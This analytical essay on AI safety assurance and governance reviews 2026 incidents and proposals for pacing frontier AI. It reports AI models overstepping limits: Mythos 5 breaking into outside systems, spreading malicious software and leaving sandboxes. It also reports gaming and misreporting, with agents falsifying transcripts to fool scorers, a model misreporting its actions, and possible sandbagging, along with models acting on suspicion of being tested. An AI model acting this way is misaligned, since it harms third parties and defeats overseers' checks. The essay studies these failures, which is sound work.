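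A check that examines one agent at a time could easily have missed this, since much of what went wrong happened between agents. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it would introduce errors into any check that relies on such records.

Other findings are more reassuring. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so the investigators could tell what they were trying to do. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that considered altering a transcript wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is quite different from the patient deception of human overseers that Kosoy feared. However, developers also use automated scores to train models and to decide which ones are safe, so a habit of deceiving scorers undermines these checks even if the model isn't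 plotting against people.

According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so a check just before release would have come too late or never happened. OpenAI has since required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

Anthropic reviewed old test records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, which it disclosed on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

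All four happened in exercises where the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

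In July Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, partly because of an experiment in which researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 transcript, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue, and that it pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to conceal evidence or had a goal beyond the exercise.

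Kosoy's question about who validates the tools comes up throughout this investigation. The model's written reasoning may leave things out. Its answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording. One interpretability tool, which describes a model's internal states in ordinary language, sometimes makes things up, so the researchers gave its results more weight when a second tool agreed. They trusted the written reasoning and the answers most because they had the most experience interpreting them, even though this kind of evidence had misled them in July.

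The pre-release audit had found no sign of misalignment this severe. In June, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 about as aligned as Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models, though it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and included signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Once Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, they always stated that the environment was simulated, which it was, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

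*Putting up Bumpers* reported in 2025 that essentially no naturally arising case of misalignment up to then would clearly have escaped thorough testing. Mythos 5 does not quite refute that, since a suitable test exposed the fault immediately, but developers designed the test after the failure had shown them what to look for. Correcting mistakes this way can work when incidents do little damage, but not when the first failure is catastrophic.

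Later monitoring tests gave more support for using many checks. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. One group of monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. In this case, one layer of monitoring would have made up for the failure of another. But the monitors that failed relied on the model's own account of its situation, so additional monitors of the same kind could have failed for the same reason.

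These were not isolated cases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during its cyber testing. Mythos 5 took most of them, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones for root causes. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

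### Models that suspect a test

The next results looked much better. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

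Checking alignment is difficult because models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also tried to measure whether models act on this suspicion. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a behavioral audit, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

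If Mythos 5.2 acts on a suspicion of being tested in 43% of sandbox scenarios, and never leaves the sandbox in those, its rate of leaving in the other 57% would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%. For the whole improvement to be an illusion, suspicion would have to suppress the behavior in about 92% of scenarios. That seems unlikely given the audit figure, but the British figure means nobody can rule it out, because the model may act on its suspicion more often than Anthropic's tools detect.

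A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would if it knew otherwise. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model was far more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but about equally likely to proceed. When a message stated that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. That estimate is more useful than the frequency of suspicion, because people can still test a model that suspects every test but behaves the same regardless.

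Developers probably cannot stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested just by cleaning the training data. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which researchers removed the examples that showed awareness of testing. Awareness still rose during training. The speaker expects the same at every company that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. If so, every behavioral test shares this weakness, and the least affected checks are those that examine a model's internal states or monitor it in real use.

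### When a model fails the check

Even a good check is useless if the developer patches what it can and continues regardless. Kosoy said in 2023 that companies did this. The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, these tested whether the model stayed within the authorized scope of a task and reported the actions it had taken.

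OpenAI publicly gave up a more capable product because of an alignment test, which is more than Kosoy's account would have predicted. But OpenAI may still be applying the economic criterion, since customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. A harder test is whether OpenAI would give up a model that users loved and that failed alignment testing only on evidence from its internal states.

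Canceling a release also falls short of the loop's rule, which is that capability work waits until the developer has fixed the problem. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It followed the rule only if it removed the cause of the deception, rather than training away the symptoms, and held off capability work in the meantime. Its response to the Hugging Face incident came closer to the rule, because it paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the big run on August 28 after setting new safety and security requirements.

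Anthropic, by contrast, insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. In September it released Mythos 5.1, which matched or exceeded the older model's hacking ability and still misbehaved in about 30% of the replications. This resembles the pattern Kosoy described, except that the fault was shrinking while capabilities grew.

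One problem is that nobody has a clear pass mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgments about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold "a function of vibes". The company gathers a great deal of data, sees the numbers rise, and then decides whether they have risen too far. He thinks most of the decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A developer that sets its own pass mark can lower it, and will be most tempted to when a rival is about to pull ahead.

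## Careful developers and the rivals who learn from them

Kosoy's information-security objection to incrementalism is that a developer can set a strict safety standard, keep to it, and still make the world less safe if its rivals learn of each advance before anyone has aligned it.

### How an advance spreads

Until an incrementalist developer has aligned its latest advance, nobody knows how to make that advance safe. If it leaks before then, careless developers can build further advances on it. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the advance secret until it is aligned, or governments would have to stop others from exploiting it. If a leak coincided with a sudden jump in capabilities, careful developers could fall behind rivals who were too weak to have won the race by themselves.

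In 2023 Kosoy thought that AI companies were nowhere near able to keep such secrets. Even the safety-conscious ones published many technical details. They did not select employees for exceptional trustworthiness or for understanding the risks, and many of them would eventually work elsewhere. Nondisclosure agreements offer little protection, because a company cannot easily detect a breach, or prove one once others have modified the technique. She also doubted that the companies' computer security was very good, and contrasted them with military and government bodies that handle classified information.

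Selling a model also lets rivals *distill* it, which means training their own model on its answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list distillation among the ways Chinese developers gain from American work, along with smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, purchased training environments and the use of American models as research assistants. They think distillation deserves special attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. American developers have also learned from Chinese ones. According to *America First*, an essay on Chinese open models, Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models.

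Kosoy compares incrementalism to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how to defend against it. Critics object that this research creates the threat it is meant to prepare for, and that one accident could release the pathogen. Kosoy finds the rationale for incrementalism similarly dubious, because developers search by trial and error for designs they do not understand, select them only for capability, and hope to make them safe afterwards. The comparison is weaker if rivals would soon find the same AI advance anyway, since a careful developer then adds less danger by finding it first. A virologist can usually assume that nobody else is a few months away from making and selling the same pathogen.

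She concedes that theoretical discoveries can leak too, but thinks those leaks are less dangerous. Only some of the discoveries help anyone build more capable AI, and researchers can try to leave those until last. A careless developer who obtains such a discovery usually still has to turn it into a working system. And if dangerous advances come only from well-understood theory, people are more likely to foresee the danger. The theory-first strategy should therefore retain some of its safety benefit if regulation fails to stop everyone else, whereas incrementalists would already have produced the most dangerous kind of knowledge.

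However, the difficulty of turning theory into practice protects us less than it did in 2023. One Anthropic employee said that in current research, humans come up with the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. A careless developer with such models could turn a leaked theorem into a working system much sooner. Kosoy's other reasons do not depend on this difficulty.

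### A model of the race

Leaks help rivals keep up, and a developer with a rival close behind may be tempted to take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this temptation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is small, teams differ little in capability, so they can win mainly by taking risks.

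Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward that team. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to 0.42, while the other's payoff falls to 0.32. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5. At that point neither team gains by changing its choice alone, which is called a *Nash equilibrium*. For example, a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of disaster is now 50%. If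 the teams had agreed on complete safety, each would have expected 0.50 instead of 0.25.

With *n* uninformed teams, the equilibrium level of safety is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams in the same example would each choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. A team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, and with more competitors it wins less often, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

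The result changes if each team knows only its own capability *x*. Each then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. In the two-team example, each chooses *x*/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader can therefore set its safety level at Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With two teams the lead averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67%. The table gives the chance of disaster in this example and three variations.

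| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, less enmity (*µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability matters more (*µ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams almost always makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because with more teams the winner is more likely to be strong enough to win while being careful.

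Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were effectively in the first column, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which route would work. Today companies publish their benchmark scores, which puts them closer to the last column. Nobody knows the right values of *µ* and *e*, so the percentages are not reliable forecasts. The relation between lead and safety is more useful, because it shows that a developer slightly ahead of a rival it greatly fears cannot take many precautions without risking its lead.

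The model leaves out leaks, since it treats each team's capability as independent of the others'. We can add them by assuming that they halve the leader's advantage, which also halves the level of safety it can maintain without losing its lead. In the two-team example with full information, this raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap in hacking skill is somewhat larger. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government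 estimate of four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October.

The gap between countries is similar. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

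These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could arise because private testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance. American companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this may be widening the real gap.

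Spending much more than a rival has not produced a long lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in a year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet a Zhipu model came within six to seven months of the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill.

### What a leader can gain by slowing down alone

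Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and the follower keeps up its usual pace. If the leader stops, its lead lasts seven months. Slowing down instead doesn't gain more time for safety work. At half speed, the lead lasts 14 months, but the leader makes seven months of ordinary progress in that time, so it still gains only seven months. That is less than the nine-month cycle of aligning and checking a model in the earlier example. A single American company usually has even less time, because its closest rivals are American.

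But the follower might not keep up its usual pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current gap matters less than the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. A follower can reach the frontier by copying, but it cannot go further by copying alone. If half of its progress comes from the leader's work, it might catch up in about seven months and then advance at only half its former speed. So the leaks that make a leader's advances dangerous also make its restraint more effective. *America First* concludes that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues, conversely, that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

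China's plans may make this more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China works to catch up in chip production and expects its greatest strength to be in applying AI. A country following that strategy has less reason to overtake a leader that slows down. But it could change strategy if it saw a chance to take the lead, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on American work. It is therefore risky for a leader either to use up its lead expecting followers to slow down or to race expecting that they won't.

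### Secrecy, security and sabotage

A leader could try to stop the leaks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced AI as a national-security problem and calls for strong information security around model weights and close tracking of AI chips, mainly to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Kosoy's objection also covers ideas, which are harder to contain because a researcher who changes jobs can take along a method for building many models, while stolen weights provide only one. The strategy paper counts patching known software flaws as an easy part of security, and lists insider threats and lost productivity among the hard parts.

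Secrecy can also make development less safe. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. Secrecy may also keep out independent evaluators who could have caught a misaligned model. A developer can admit evaluators under strict confidentiality, but each additional person who sees the work could leak it.

Hendrycks and colleagues' central proposal is to deter rivals from racing ahead. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, the others have reason to fear it whether or not it keeps control of its AI. They can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, through covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers. If the threat is credible, no state can expect to win the race,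 so each has less reason to cut precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, states would have to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

If this kind of deterrence worked, a country could slow down without relying on its lead, because it could stop a rival from exploiting the delay. It would not need transformative AI to do so. But each side would have to recognize a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as one. Recursive self-improvement could happen inside existing data centers that look much the same from outside, with no obvious moment to strike. A state that hides its research to prevent leaks also makes its projects harder to detect, which weakens the deterrent.

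The paper's historical examples are not very encouraging either. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built the bomb. Sabotaging a data center would be far less drastic than nuclear war, which makes the threat more credible, but a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate.

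### The argument against pausing alone

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It argued that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group, because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the missing wider deliberation. If a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so verifiably. A coordinated slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to act under the same conditions, and each would need to know that the others had done so.

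Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. The two-team example has this structure. A team that chooses complete safety while the other does not mostly hands the other the victory, which is why Anthropic wants a pause to be shared and verifiable. Verification gives developers more information about one another, which makes an unrestrained race more dangerous in the model. But it also lets them make an agreement they can trust, which could move them out of the equilibrium.

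A pause that "accomplishes much less" can still accomplish something. Lifland favors an early American pause partly because it would show China that the US is serious before negotiations begin. The race model cannot represent this, since its teams make a single choice and never negotiate. A company could pause to send a similar signal to its own government and competitors, though it would have a smaller lead to use up.

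Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that the call came from a front-runner, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that it was not a genuine call to slow down and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, since Elon Musk would never agree. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September both Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had responded favorably to Amodei's proposal for pacing. That counts against Giansiracusa's prediction, although approving of a proposal is much easier than following it. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but asks whether the company winning the race should set its pace.

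### An excuse for every racer

Any developer can argue that it shouldn't pause until the others do, because each can believe that it is the most careful. In testimony to the Canadian parliament, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger described this reasoning as "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He thinks the companies wrongly assume that nobody can defuse the race, when governments could restrict the chips it depends on. In a speech at the UN Security Council, Yoshua Bengio complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

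Grace (2026) adds in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry is no evidence of treasure. *Against racing to AGI*, co-written by Leonard Dung, similarly argues that proponents of racing to artificial general intelligence underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. If AI is likely enough to escape its builder's control, even a selfish developer should not want to be first.

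Defenders of racing can answer that some rivals would be worse than others. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." In the race model, this amounts to claiming that *e* is high, which may well be correct. But a high *e* also makes the race more dangerous, because each side takes more risks to avoid losing. It is therefore a reason both to stay ahead and to look harder for an agreement.

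Whether a careful developer helps by staying in the race depends mostly on how its presence affects the others. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the careful developer wins and 40% if its rival wins, and each is equally likely to win. The total risk is 30%, compared with 40% if the careful developer drops out. But suppose its presence also speeds up the rival and makes both cut corners, so that the chances of disaster rise to 35% and 50%. The total risk is then 42.5%, which is higher than if the careful developer had left. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, believes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Nobody has measured by how much, and developers have a strong interest in assuming the effect is small. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that for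 years he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to check whether a developer supports rules that would bind both its rivals and itself. Anthropic has promised research on verifying a pause and let in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. OpenAI's record is more mixed. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards not yet required by governments, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Those safeguards may be worthwhile, but they do not restrict OpenAI's competitors as an audit law would.

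## Slowing development without stopping it

An audit law binds every developer but doesn't limit how fast they go. *Pacing* adds a limit on how quickly capabilities may improve, without stopping them from improving. It falls in the middle of Kosoy's scale, between waiting for one system to be aligned and stopping frontier work altogether. Amodei proposed a version in September 2026. He wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this, but that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

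His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun the first step.

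The idea already had support inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Because this was a request for tools, people who disagreed about when or how much to slow down could all sign it.

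Tools for slowing development are difficult to design. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likens pacing to flattening a curve, with the speed of development adjusted to what institutions can cope with. Leicht prefers this to a pause, after which progress might resume under worse conditions, but says nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. The main proposals for slowing development limit quite different things.

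### Safety frameworks

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company must have before it trains or uses such a model. The company tests its models for those capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. If the safeguards are ready in time, the framework doesn't slow development.

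The promises to pause have become more conditional. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause training whenever capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. A new version in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals did not. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

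A company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, or interpret a borderline test result in its favor. It could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which would bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

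In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

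The AI Futures Project described a stricter version, in which several outside assessors estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an existential catastrophe and the government sets a maximum. Its example assumes a 75% chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed. The group supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, that means a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, since three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a takeover. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to permit.

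A risk limit is attractive because it rewards whatever makes development safer. A company could keep going by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. A simple speed limit would not reward either step. But a risk limit depends on accurate estimates from assessors, and companies would press them for lower numbers. Nobody can currently estimate a company's monthly risk precisely enough to tell 0.5% from 5%. The AI Futures Project originally considered a risk limit the ideal system if governments had time to prepare it. By December 2026, Lifland was arguing that it was the wrong way to pace development for the time being, and preferred limits on computing power.

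### Pauses triggered by tests

A developer that stops after a bad test result falls behind rivals whose models may have the same problem. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two governance researchers, proposed *coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. They all resume once they have studied the failure and added adequate safeguards. The developers could do this voluntarily, under a contract, when a shared auditor triggers the pause, or because the law requires it.

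Competition law is an obstacle to private agreements to slow down, because rivals who agree to withhold products can look like a cartel. Developers can also avoid triggering a pause by testing late, or by testing only the models they sell, which may be well behind their internal ones. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on newly published Anthropic data, the company's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its in-house capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. That gap was larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

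Once a pause begins, someone has to verify that training has stopped. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their computing power on *external inference*, which means running existing models for customers. Companies would keep their revenue, and auditors would have a simple rule to check. But a company could still stockpile training data beforehand and keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so it might resume training from a stronger position. The group therefore treats a full pause as a stopgap until more precise limits are ready.

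### Waiting periods

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed. It could sell the model in the meantime. He suggests a period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment.

Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

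| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

All of these are much longer than the two to three days that the same model gave for Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining.

The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The second assumes that developers keep to the 14 days throughout the period of fastest progress. All the figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, which remained very uncertain even after METR's assessment at Anthropic. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any one figure.

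A fixed wait before using each new model slows progress more when progress is fast. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the model doing the work. Without a wait, d*A*/d*t* = *rA*, so capability grows exponentially at rate *r*. With a wait of *L* months, the model from *L* months ago does the research, and the growth rate falls to the *g* that satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gL*). A wait of two and a half months would stretch a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 5.1 months, making progress 1.4 times slower, and a doubling time of one month to 2.2 months, making progress 2.2 times slower. This is also a likely reason why the delays in the table are longer for white-collar work, which AI would automate later, when progress is faster.

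People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose a waiting period, since it would have little downside if they are right. The wait also lets the public use each model before the company's own researchers can build on it, which gives outsiders time to find faults. A misaligned model also has to wait before it can sabotage safety research or shape its successor. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months, several times longer than Amodei proposed.

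Calendar dates are easier to check than capability scores, but the rule must still specify which models have to wait and what they may not do. If it covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release a series of small improvements, none significant by itself. Auditors would need to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in a colleague's training code is helping to build the next model. An exception for safety research would be valuable, but it would give companies a reason to describe other research as safety work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out a more basic loophole: a company could run the new model on chips that nobody monitors. Enforcing almost any limit on AI research therefore requires reliable information about how a company is using all its chips.

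### Caps on computing power for research

Such an account could also support a direct limit on the computing power used to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, including who started it and how many chip-hours it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, a company cuts capability work from 66% to 20% of its computing power and uses most of the difference to serve more customers.

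They roughly estimate that a 15% cap beginning in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. That is much longer than the delay from the waiting periods, but they think it is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to prepare something more durable. The estimate is plausible given Cotra's formula for algorithmic progress, in which labor and computing power matter equally. A cut from 66% to 15% is 4.4-fold, which would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress if labor stayed the same. The effect would be larger the more of the research AI agents do, because they also run on the capped chips. It would be smaller if companies dropped their least useful experiments first.

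It matters that the cap applies to a company's total research rather than to the size of a single training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in existence. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding the threshold in one run. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

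#### What counts as capability work

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI agents to support either. They admit they have no precise definition.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply to a given project. Restricting the activities it covers should also slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety research and serving outside customers. In doubtful cases they would count a project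 as capability work, since mistakenly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. They largely ignore work that uses little computing power.

That last choice leaves a gap because a good idea may need only a small experiment to confirm it, and AI agents can increasingly come up with and test such ideas themselves. The cap would still slow the large experiments needed to show that an idea works at full scale.

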